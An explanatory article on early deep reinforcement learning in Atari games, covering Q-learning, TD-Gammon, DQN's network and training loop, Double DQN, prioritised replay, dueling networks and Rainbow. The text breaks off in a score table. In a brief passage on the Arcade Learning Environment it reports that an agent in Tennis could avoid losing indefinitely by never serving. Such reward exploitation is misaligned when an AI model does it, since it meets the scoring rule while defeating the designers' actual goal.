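# Early deep reinforcement learning in games and its relation to training from human preferences

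## Learning from reward, and the state of the field before 2013

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with several layers to judge or choose those actions. The field took its modern shape with *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), in which researchers at the London company DeepMind trained a single network design to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the score in Atari games with human judgements. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. Developers later applied that method to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Judging how much RLHF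 derives from the work on games requires knowing the components of both, many of which predate 2013.

### Rewards, returns and action values

Pong, on the Atari 2600 console, is a simple version of table tennis in which each side has a paddle and scores a point when the ball gets past the other side's paddle. The *agent* is the learning system that moves one paddle. At every step it receives an *observation*, here the current screen, and selects an action, such as moving the paddle up or down or leaving it still. It then receives a new screen and a *reward*, a number equal to the change in score, which is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. The first side to reach 21 wins, so the rewards for a whole game add up to between −21 and +21.

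Nearly all of those rewards are zeros. The stroke that wins a point comes some time before the point does, and an agent that went by the next reward alone could not tell a good stroke from a bad one. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now until the end of the game, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

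The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point earned 60 steps from now adds 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, to the current return.

A *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. The *action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew the correct action values could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value. The "state" here means everything about the present situation that affects the future. A single screen does not include all of this, because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore treated the whole history of screens and actions as the state in their theory.

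Action values at neighbouring steps constrain each other. The value of moving up now must equal the reward that follows at once, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over whatever next states may occur. This is the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the equation into a learning rule. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after each step it moves one entry a little way towards the right-hand side:

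$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Suppose a simplified version of Pong has only a few coarse states. In state A the ball is approaching above the paddle, and the table holds 0.20 for "up". The agent moves up, scores nothing, and lands in state B, where the ball is level with the paddle and the entries are 0.10 for "up", 0.50 for "stay" and −0.10 for "down". With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. The old entry is 0.25 below the target, so it rises by a tenth of that, to 0.225. "Up" in state A gained value, even though the agent didn't score, because it led to a valuable state. Over many games, such updates spread the value of a point backwards, one step at a time, to the moves that led to it.

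The rule only works for actions the agent tries. If "up" looks best by luck early on, an agent that always takes the best-looking action may never learn whether the others are better. The usual remedy is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest current value. *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) states that Q-learning with a finite table reaches the optimal values under mild assumptions, provided that every state-action pair keeps receiving updates.

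When an agent explores, its update can use the value of either the best action or the action it took. Suppose the agent in state B explores and takes "down". Q-learning still uses 0.50, the value of the best action. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the action taken, so its target is 0.9 × (−0.10) = −0.09, and the entry for "up" in state A falls from 0.20 to 0.171. SARSA is *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the behaviour that produced the data, including random moves. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it learns about the best policy while following another. Off-policy learning makes old data reusable, which later mattered a great deal for Atari, but it also removes a safeguard.

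### From a table to a network

No table can hold the real Pong. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, but those 1,024 bits allow about 10³⁰⁸ different settings, and an agent that sees screens has far more possible pictures to deal with. It will rarely meet the same situation twice, so it has to carry over what it learned in one state to others that resemble it. The standard tool is a *function approximator*, a formula $Q(s,a;\theta)$ with adjustable weights θ. Training changes the weights so as to shrink the squared gap between the estimate and its target:

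$$\left(\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta) \,\right)^2$$

In the simplest approximator, which is linear, a person decides which features of the screen matter, and the value is a weighted sum of them. A neural network can learn its own features, and the usual kind for images is the convolutional network. Its first layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels across. The network slides every filter over the image and records how well the pixels match at each position, producing a map of where the pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps to detect larger patterns, and the last layers combine everything into the output, such as a value for each action. Because a filter keeps the same weights at every position, a network that has learned to detect Pong's ball in one corner can detect it in the others. Lange and Riedmiller (2010),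 in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, tested this weight sharing on noisy 30-by-30-pixel pictures of a small maze divided into 36 tiles. With only 155 training images, a network with separate weights at each position chose the wrong tile for the agent's location 75% of the time, compared with 36% for a network with shared filters.

### Backgammon, and the failure to repeat it

Reinforcement learning with neural networks already had one great success. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a network that estimated the outcome of a backgammon game from the board position. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the method. On each side's turn, the network scored every legal move, and the program played the one with the best score. After each move, the learning rule adjusted the network's weights to bring the previous estimate closer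 to the new one. It also corrected earlier estimates, with smaller corrections for older ones. At the end of the game, the rule used the actual result in place of a new estimate.

Starting from random weights and a plain encoding of the board, a network with 40 hidden units reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. He then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and the new program played nearly as well as the best people in the world. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Professionals changed a standard opening play after seeing the program's analysis. The versions that challenged champions relied on human-designed features and, from 2.0 on, a short look-ahead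 search. Mnih and colleagues later wrote that TD-Gammon learned entirely by self-play and reached a superhuman level, which is a stronger claim than the original account supports.

Attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success at backgammon in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Tesauro had anticipated some of the reasons. In backgammon, the dice produce varied positions, so the program explores without needing a special method for it. Games end even when both sides move at random, so there is always a result to learn from. A small change in position also usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning. The network learned simple rules of thumb first, such as "exposed pieces are bad", and these were enough to play better than a human beginner. Tesauro doubted that early progress would be as easy in chess and Go.

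Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, went further and dropped the learning rule altogether. Their network began with all 3,980 weights at zero. In each round it played a copy of itself with random noise added to the weights, and if the copy won, they moved the network's weights slightly towards the copy's. After about 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program. (Tesauro had trained Pubeval on human experts' preferences between moves, an early case of a machine learning a game from human preferences.) Pollack and Blair concluded that Tesauro's learning method helped but was not essential, and that backgammon itself and the self-play set-up accounted for much of the success. Their experiment makes backgammon a poor guide to other games, but it does not show that the learning rule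 contributed nothing. Their network lost most of its games to Pubeval, whereas Tesauro's had nearly drawn with a world champion.

### Estimates that run away

When an approximator supplies its own training targets, its errors can compound. In 1995, Leemon Baird published a small constructed problem in which the weights grow without limit, even though every reward is zero and the approximator can represent the right answer exactly.

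An example with two states shows how. A single weight $w$ gives the first state a value of $w$ and the second a value of $2w$. The first state leads to the second, which ends the game, and neither step gives a reward, so the correct weight is zero. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an update at the first state compares $w$ with the target 0.9 × 2$w$ = 1.8$w$ and so multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If the training data contain only that step, a hundred updates multiply the error by about 2,200. An update at the second state compares 2$w$ with zero and multiplies $w$ by 0.6. An agent that plays the game through visits both states equally often, so each playthrough multiplies the error by about 0.65, and the error shrinks toward zero.

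Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general result about predicting long-run costs under a fixed policy. With a linear approximator, learning converges if states appear in the data as often as they do when the system runs by itself. If some other mechanism picks the states, learning may diverge. They also gave an example in which a nonlinear approximator diverges even with proper sampling. The guarantee does not cover Q-learning with a neural network, both because Q-learning is off-policy and because the network is nonlinear.

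The theorem did not rule out the combination. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their nonlinear example "a warning rather than a ban", described its approximator as somewhat contrived, and left open whether neural networks would have the same problem. Most researchers nevertheless moved to linear methods, which had proofs but required them to design features by hand. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that games researchers before 2013 also widely thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, and that many master's theses had confirmed this.

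### Learning from stored experience

Martin Riedmiller, who later co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, kept working on neural networks. Training a network after each single step often took tens of thousands of episodes or failed. He attributed this to the fact that, unlike changing one entry in a table, updating a network for one situation can spoil the values learned for another, because every weight affects many states.

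Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration addressed this problem by storing every transition and retraining on all of them together. The program uses the current network to compute a target for each stored step, fits the network to those fixed targets by ordinary regression, then computes new targets and repeats. On a simulated pole-balancing task, 50 episodes of random pushes gave a fully successful controller in 23 of 50 trials. With 200 episodes, about two minutes of real time, all 50 trials succeeded. Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp used the method to steer a real car from driving data, without a simulator, in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes* (2007).

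In his 2005 design, Riedmiller stored the state, the action and the next state, but not the reward (he worked with costs, which the agent minimises). He regarded costs as something the designer specifies, and pointed out that the designer could change them later without collecting new experience.

Pole balancing involves two numbers, an angle and a speed. To work from images, Lange and Riedmiller first trained a separate network to compress each picture into a couple of numbers from which it could rebuild the picture, and then ran fitted Q-iteration on those numbers. In the maze, this came within half a step of the best possible route, and it did nearly as well through a video camera pointed at a monitor. This is the closest earlier work to the Atari agent, but two problems made the method hard to apply to Atari games. Each round of fitting takes more computation as the stored data grow,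 which is hard to sustain over millions of frames. The compression network also learns to rebuild pictures regardless of what matters for the task, and Pong's ball covers so few pixels that a reconstruction could omit it with almost no increase in error.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Researchers also lacked a common test that was hard enough to be interesting. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) provided one by wrapping an Atari 2600 emulator in a standard interface. An agent receives screens of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The software reads each game's score, gives the agent the change in score as reward, and signals when the game is over. It runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal playing speed, and can save a position and return to it.

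Testing on many existing games was meant to keep evaluation honest, since researchers who invent their own test problems tend to invent ones that suit their methods. Commercial programmers had made the Atari games long before, to challenge people, and each came with a score that no experimenter had tuned. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their agents on five games and then tested them on 50 others drawn at random. This exposed a weakness in one method, which tried to detect objects on the screen and did reasonably well on the five games but badly on the rest. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that later users' evaluation methods differed widely.

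For the first results, Bellemare and colleagues trained learning agents using SARSA with linear approximation on five sets of hand-made features. One set recorded which colours were present in each tile of a coarse grid, along with all pairs of such facts. Each agent trained for 5,000 games. For comparison, they ran a search program that used the emulator's save function to try out moves before choosing one.

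| Game | Random play | Best linear learner | Search with the emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.9 | −19.0 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 5.2 | 364.4 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 665 | 5,132 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 250 | 2,718 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 |

Learning agents outperformed simple fixed strategies in 40 of the 55 games. In some of the others, including Tennis, the best policy was to do nothing, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. The software needed a time limit for Tennis because an agent could avoid losing indefinitely by never serving.

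In Pong, the best learning agent lost by about 21 points to 2, while the search program won without conceding a point. So a computer could play the console's games well if it could try out moves in a perfect copy of the game and spend around 15 seconds on each decision. A learning agent had only the screen, the score and its own past attempts to work from.

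## How the deep Q-network learned to act from screen pixels

The deep Q-network (DQN) had no more information than the linear learners did, but it learned its own features. It combines Q-learning with a convolutional network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a value for each action. DeepMind built the first version for seven games in 2013. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) describes the second version, which had a larger network and a second method for stabilizing training, and was trained on 49 games. Almost none of DQN's parts were new. Experience replay, for example, which stores and reuses past steps, dates back to Long-Ji Lin's work in the early 1990s. DQN was new in combining these parts in a way that kept a large network stable over tens of millions of steps.

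### From the screen to the network's input

The emulator draws a colour picture 210 pixels high and 160 wide sixty times a second. The 2015 agent's program compares each picture it uses with the one just before it and keeps the higher value at every pixel. It does this because the console could show only a few moving objects at once, and many games got around the limit by drawing some objects in even frames and others in odd ones. A program that used a single frame could therefore miss an enemy.

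The program then keeps only the brightness of each pixel and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels, which reduces 33,600 coloured pixels to 7,056 numbers. It stacks the four most recent pictures, making 28,224 numbers. The stack shows which way Pong's ball is moving, but it only roughly represents the full history because it leaves out older pictures. Mnih and colleagues report that stacking three or five pictures also worked.

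The agent also looks at only every fourth frame. It chooses an action and repeats it until it looks again, so it makes 15 decisions per second of play and its stack covers about a fifth of a second. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so skipping frames lets the agent play roughly four times as many games for the same computation. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to the 2013 agent when it looked at every fourth frame, so Mnih and colleagues switched to every third frame for that game alone. The 2015 agent used every fourth frame in all games, and merging neighbouring frames probably made the exception unnecessary.

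### The network

The stack passes through three convolutional layers. The first has 32 filters, each covering an 8-by-8 patch of all four pictures, so a filter can respond to movement, such as a bright spot that is on the left of the patch in the oldest picture and on the right in the newest. The filters move across the image four pixels at a time (a *stride* of 4), so each produces a 20-by-20 map. The second layer's 64 filters combine these maps into 64 maps of 9 by 9, and the third layer turns those into 64 maps of 7 by 7. After each layer, a *rectifier* replaces negative numbers with zero. Without such a step, several layers in a row could compute only what a single linear layer can.

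Each of the resulting 3,136 numbers feeds into every unit in a layer of 512, and those units feed the outputs. The layer sizes imply about 1.7 million adjustable weights, of which 95% connect the last set of maps to the 512 units and very few are in the convolutional filters that process the image.

| | 2013 agent | 2015 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | shrunk, then cropped to 84 × 84 | whole screen shrunk to 84 × 84 |
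| First convolutional layer | 16 filters, 8 × 8, stride 4 | 32 filters, 8 × 8, stride 4 |
| Second convolutional layer | 32 filters, 4 × 4, stride 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4, stride 2 |
| Third convolutional layer | none | 64 filters, 3 × 3, stride 1 |
| Fully connected layer | 256 units | 512 units |
| Experience replay | yes | yes |
| Target network | no | yes |
| Training frames | 10 million | 50 million |

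The cropping in 2013 had a mundane cause: the graphics-card code that the team used accepted only square images.

Both versions have one output for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Riedmiller's earlier networks took a state and an action as input and returned one value, so a program had to run the network once for each action to compare them. Both versions of the deep Q-network compute all the values in a single run, and the agent picks the action with the largest value.

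Mnih and colleagues list the prior knowledge they built into the 2015 agent. They used a convolutional network, which presupposes that the input consists of images. The agent received the score, the number of possible actions and, in games that display it, the number of remaining lives, but not which action was "up" and which was "fire". The linear learners had used more prior knowledge, such as subtracting the background and treating each of the 128 colours as a separate channel, which comes close to labelling objects in games that draw each kind of object in its own colour.

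The life count gave the program more help than it might seem, because during training the program treated the loss of a life as the end of the game. No reward can follow the end, so any action that led to a lost life acquired a low value, even in games where losing a life did not reduce the score. The settings also reflected some knowledge of the games, since the team chose the learning rate, memory size and similar quantities by an informal search on five of them (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and then used the same values for all 49. Each game had its own network, which started from random weights, so the "single agent" of the 2015 results was one algorithm with one set of settings, trained separately on each game.

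### The loss and the training loop

DQN keeps two copies of the network. One, with weights θ, chooses the actions and learns. The other, the *target network*, has weights θ⁻ copied from the first at intervals and held fixed in between. Training reduces the following loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim U(D)}\left[\left(\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \,\right)^2\right]$$

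Here $D$ is the stored experience, and $U(D)$ means the program draws from it uniformly at random. The rest of the formula is the squared difference between an estimate and its Q-learning target, which is now computed with the older weights. The training loop runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses an action epsilon-greedily from the network's outputs.
2. The emulator carries out the action and returns a reward and a new picture.
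3. The program stores the old stack, the action, the reward and the new stack in the replay memory. Once the memory holds a million steps, each new one overwrites the oldest.
4. After every fourth step, the program draws 32 stored steps at random and computes a target for each. If the game ended at that step, the target is the reward alone.
5. It changes the weights θ slightly to bring the 32 estimates closer to their targets.
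6. Every 10,000 steps it copies θ into the target network.

The probability that the agent picks a random action, ε, starts at 1, so at first the agent plays entirely at random. ε then falls steadily to 0.1 over the first million steps and stays there. Since the program draws 32 samples from the replay memory for every four new steps, it uses each step eight times on average before the step drops out of the memory.

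The word "frame" is ambiguous in this literature. Mnih and colleagues report training for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames would last less than ten days, so they must have counted only the frames at which the agent acted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) gives the same training run as 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, and reports that it took about a week on one graphics processor. At four frames per step, the replay memory holds about the last 18 hours of play, and the target network changes every 11 minutes of game time.

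### Three sources of instability

The theory behind Q-learning did not guarantee that training a neural network with it would converge. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons why such training may become unstable.

Gradient methods work best when the examples in a batch are independent, but successive observations in a game resemble each other, so 32 consecutive steps of Pong show nearly the same picture. Training on them risks the problem Riedmiller had found in smaller networks, where learning about one situation makes the value estimates for others worse. Drawing steps at random from the replay memory gives a batch that mixes many different episodes and moments.

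The data also depend on the policy. If the network comes to rate "left" slightly above "right" in most situations, the agent goes left, and nearly all its new data come from the left side of the screen. A small update could then reverse the preference and shift the data to the right side. Because of this feedback, an agent that trained only on its latest steps could get stuck or diverge. With a memory of a million steps, the training data average over many past policies and change slowly. But the network must then learn from behaviour that its current policy would no longer produce. That requires an off-policy method, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning despite its weaker guarantees.

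Replay does not address the last of the three, the link between an estimate and its own target. Successive screens look alike, so an update that raises the value of an action on one screen usually raises the values on the next screen too. The target depends on those values, so it also rises, and later updates raise the estimate further. The target network interrupts this loop because updates to θ don't change the target until the next copy.

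In the earlier two-state example, training on the first state alone multiplied the weight $w$ by about 2,200 in a hundred updates. With a target network, the target stays at 1.8 times the old $w$ for all hundred updates. The weight levels off near that value, so the error grows by a factor of only 1.8. But it grows by the same factor again after every copy, so a target network slows the divergence without preventing it. Training on the second state as well prevented it in that example, and a large replay memory makes it less likely that such data are missing. Mnih and colleagues claim only that delaying changes to the target makes divergence "much more unlikely".

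In the lecture *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025), a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that experience replay and the target network both bring DQN closer to Riedmiller's fitted Q-iteration. The two methods differ in how much computation they need. Mnih and colleagues thought the hundreds of rounds of fitting in Riedmiller's method would take too much computation for a large network. DQN makes 2,500 updates between two copies of the target network. Each update uses 32 samples, so DQN draws 80,000 samples in that time from a memory of a million. An update takes the same amount of computation however much experience the agent has stored.

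### Clipping rewards and errors

A point in Pong adds 1 to the score, while a single event in other games can add hundreds or thousands. Larger errors cause larger updates, so a learning rate that suits Pong could ruin the network in a high-scoring game. To avoid this, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. With a discount factor of 0.99, no return can then exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in any game.

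They limited the errors too. Suppose the agent scores in Breakout and the program later draws that step from memory. The reward is 1, the target network's best value for the next state is 10, and the current network's value for the action is 9. The target is

$$1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$$

and the error is 10.9 − 9 = 1.9. With an ordinary squared loss, the push on the weights would be proportional to 1.9. DQN cuts the error to 1 first, so the estimate moves in the same direction with about half the force. An error of 0.4 would pass through unchanged, and an error of 19 would push no harder than an error of 1. In effect the loss is quadratic for small errors and a straight line for large ones, so a few wildly wrong estimates cannot dominate a batch.

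Clipping rewards changes the task, unlike clipping errors, which only slows the correction. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but the agent receives 1 for either. It learns to maximise the discounted number of scoring events, so it has no reason to pass up three dots for a ghost. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this could hurt performance. Clipping makes no difference in Pong, where all rewards are already 1, −1 or 0. In other games, the researchers trained the agent on clipped rewards but judged it by the real score. They had adjusted the reward to make learning easier, even though their method supposedly needed only the game's own score.

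### How much each device contributed

Mnih and colleagues tested the two stabilising devices, replay and the target network, by training agents on five games with each one on or off. They tried three learning rates for each combination and stopped after 10 million frames, a fifth of the full training. They measured the average score every 250,000 frames and reported the highest average each agent reached. Parr reproduces the results, rounded, from slides by David Silver of DeepMind.

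| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without replay or the target network, the agent learned very little in some of the games, scoring close to random play in Breakout (about 1.7) and River Raid (1,339). Replay made the larger difference in four of the five games, and in Breakout the agent reached three quarters of the full score with replay alone. In Seaquest, the target network helped slightly more, adding 727 points to the bare agent's score while replay added 547. Together they added 2,618 points, more than the sum of their separate gains.

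The comparison probably overstates the complete agent's advantage somewhat. Apart from the learning rate, every agent used the standard settings, which the team had presumably chosen with both experience replay and the target network in place, and three of the five games had been used in that search. Reporting each agent's best of 40 measurements has the opposite effect because it hides the collapses of an unstable agent. Neither effect could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one in Breakout, where the complete agent scored 317 and the agent without either technique scored 3. However, the experiment does not show whether a different network or another source of varied data would have needed the same techniques. The 2013 agent had no target network, and Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of its seven games.

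They also replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer while keeping replay and the target network. Performance suffered then too, so these two stabilising techniques alone did not account for the agent's performance.

### Values that look sensible but run too high

The action values predicted by a trained DQN often track the game in ways a person can follow. In one sequence from Pong, all actions have values near 0.7 as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. The paddle is in the wrong place. As the ball gets closer, the value of "down" drops to −0.9, because moving down would now lose the point, while the value of "up" stays high. After the agent hits the ball, the values climb towards 1. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a bouncing ball, the predicted value is about 17 while the agent works on the lowest rows. It rises to about 21 just before the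 ball breaks through to the space above the wall, where it can bounce around and clear many bricks unaided.

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues also monitored these values to check whether training was stable. Average scores jumped up and down between measurements, because a slight change in the weights can send the agent into quite different parts of a game. The average predicted value, measured on a fixed set of screens, rose much more smoothly, which they took as evidence of stable learning.

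A smooth curve can still be wrong. When van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's predictions with the returns that its policies went on to earn, the predictions were too high in all 49 games, though by varying amounts. The cause lies in the maximum inside the Q-learning target. Suppose that four actions are all worth exactly 10, and that the network's estimates are 9, 9.5, 10.5 and 11. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the largest, 11, which is too high by 1. Taking a maximum selects for errors in the upward direction. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that this must happen whenever all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value and the errors average to zero without all being zero. If the mean squared error is $C$, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least

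$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

and usually by more. For independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, which is 0.6 with four actions and 0.89 with 18.

If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions. In practice, the excess differs between states, and each training target carries it into the estimate for the preceding state. In the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply during training.

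The repair uses two sets of estimates, one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate it. Hado van Hasselt had proposed this *double Q-learning* in 2010 for tables of values. DQN already has a second network, so the new agent, Double DQN, needs only a changed target:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\right)$$

In the example, the current network picks the action it rates at 11. The target network, whose errors are partly different, may rate that action at 9.8, which is the value used in the target. The two networks are not independent, since one is an old copy of the other. Immediately after each copy they are identical, and the method reverts to ordinary Q-learning. For this reason, van Hasselt and colleagues tripled the interval between copies in a tuned version.

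With DQN's settings otherwise unchanged, Double DQN raised the median score across 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human tester is 100%. It did better than DQN in 30 games and worse in 18, and both agents scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The score rose from 233% to 617% in Road Runner but fell by half in Centipede. Double DQN also removed much of the instability in Asterix and Wizard of Wor. This result is more informative than the scores because van Hasselt and colleagues traced the instability to a specific bias that changing one line could reduce, rather than to the general hazard of combining off-policy learning with a neural network.

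### Choosing what to replay

Uniform sampling is as likely to replay a step in which nothing happened as the step in which the agent first scored. Mnih and colleagues had named this as a limitation of their replay memory. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) illustrated the problem in *Prioritized Experience Replay* with an artificial task called the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of $n$ successive states, and a single wrong choice ends the attempt without reward. With 16 states, random play succeeds on average once in 65,536 attempts. The memory then holds one useful success among many near-identical failures, and uniform sampling rarely selects it.

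Schaul and colleagues sampled each step according to how wrong the network had been about it. If $\delta_i$ is the error at step $i$ when the program last trained on it, the probability of drawing that step is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\,\omega}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\omega}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

where ε is here a small constant that keeps every step in play. The exponent ω sets the strength of the preference. At ω = 0 the sampling is uniform. At 0.6, the value they settled on for this version, a step with ten times the error of another comes up about four times as often. New steps enter with the highest priority, so the network sees each at least once.

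Always replaying the step with the largest error would be simpler but works badly. The program updates a step's error only when it replays that step, so a step with a small error at first might never be replayed. Random rewards also produce large errors even when there is nothing to learn, and the network would overfit to the few steps it kept replaying.

Even the softened version distorts the estimates. If an action leads to a reward in one case out of ten, and the program replays the rewarded cases more often, the action will look better than it is. Schaul and colleagues corrected for this by shrinking the updates from steps that come up too often. In a memory of $N$ steps, each update receives the weight

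$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

scaled so that the largest weight is 1. At β = 1 the correction is complete. They began at 0.4 and reached 1 only at the end of training, reasoning that a small bias hardly matters while the policy and the targets are still changing. Added to DQN, prioritised replay gave better results than uniform replay in 41 of 49 games.

### Separating the state from the action

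In much of a game it makes little difference what the agent does. When the ball in Pong is travelling away, every action has about the same value, but DQN must learn that value separately for each output. Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the network so that it splits in two after the convolutional layers. One branch produces a single number $V(s)$, the value of the situation. The other produces an *advantage* $A(s,a)$ for each action, which measures how much better or worse that action is than the others. The network then combines them:

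$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

If $V$ is 5 and three actions have advantages of 2, 0 and 1, the network subtracts the average advantage of 1 from each and adds $V$, which gives action values of 6, 4 and 5. If it didn't subtract the average, it could add 100 to $V$ and take 100 from every advantage without changing any action value, so neither $V$ nor the advantages would be meaningful on their own.

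Training on any one action now also improves $V$, which improves the estimates for all the other actions. In a driving game, Wang and colleagues found that the value branch responded to the road, while the advantage branch responded only when cars were immediately ahead, which is when steering matters.

### Rainbow

The three fixes address separate weaknesses, so a single agent can use all of them. In a conference tutorial on deep reinforcement learning, Silver (2016) reported that together they tripled DQN's mean score. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) added three more fixes.

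*Multi-step targets* use several real rewards before relying on an estimate. Rainbow adds three steps of rewards to the discounted estimated value of the state reached after them, so each update carries information about a reward back three steps instead of one.

*Distributional learning* predicts the probabilities of different returns instead of a single expected return. For each action, Rainbow's network assigns probabilities to 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. An action that always returns 2 and one that returns 10 or −6 with equal chance have the same expected value, but the network represents them differently. The fixed range is crude because it cannot represent values above 20, such as those DQN predicted in Breakout.

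*Noisy networks* replace epsilon-greedy exploration with random noise in the network's layers. The agent always picks the action with the highest output, but the noise varies which action that is. The network learns how much noise to keep, and it can keep more in situations it has not yet learned well. Epsilon-greedy exploration adds the same share of random actions everywhere, which works poorly in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must carry out a long series of actions before it earns any reward.

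Across 57 games, Rainbow matched DQN's best median score after 7 million emulator frames, about 32 hours of play, whereas DQN had trained on 200 million. By 44 million frames, Rainbow had overtaken every earlier agent in the comparison. Hessel and colleagues used the same settings for all games, as Mnih and colleagues had. They could not search every combination of settings for Rainbow's six components, so they tuned only the most sensitive settings, by hand. They preferred the median to the mean because scores far above human level in a few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean, which is a reason to read the tripled mean of 2016 with some caution.

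### Doing without replay and target networks

All of these agents kept the replay memory and the target network, and prioritised replay and Double DQN used them in additional ways. Another early approach was to run many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own game, and combine their updates. The copies are in different situations at any moment, so their data are varied without storing old steps. Silver's tutorial called this a viable alternative to experience replay. A3C, the best-known early system of this kind, also learned a policy directly, which makes it a policy-gradient method. According to Parr, the most popular method in the field by autumn 2025 was another policy-gradient method, PPO.

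Plain Q-learning can also work with parallel games. PQN, introduced by Matteo Gallici and colleagues in 2024, has neither a replay memory nor a target network. It gathers fresh data from many games at once and trains on them immediately. To keep training stable, it uses layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the signals inside each layer of a network to a common range. DQN did not have this. The 2015 ablation therefore shows what one particular network needed when it learned from a single game at a time.

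Without the memory, an agent discards its data after one round of training and must collect more. This hardly matters with an emulator, which can run hundreds of copies of Pong faster than real time, but it would have been a serious problem for Riedmiller, who had only one car and 20 minutes to work with.

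## What human-level meant, and where the agents fell short

The 2015 paper's claim of "human-level control", made in its title, rests on scores from 49 games and on one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours. DQN scored well above earlier learning programs in most of the games. How its scores compare with human ability depends a good deal on which human played and for how long.

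### The first seven games

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues compared their agent's average scores with those of random play, the best linear learners, and an expert player, whose score was the median after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random play | Best linear learner | DQN (2013) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
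| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
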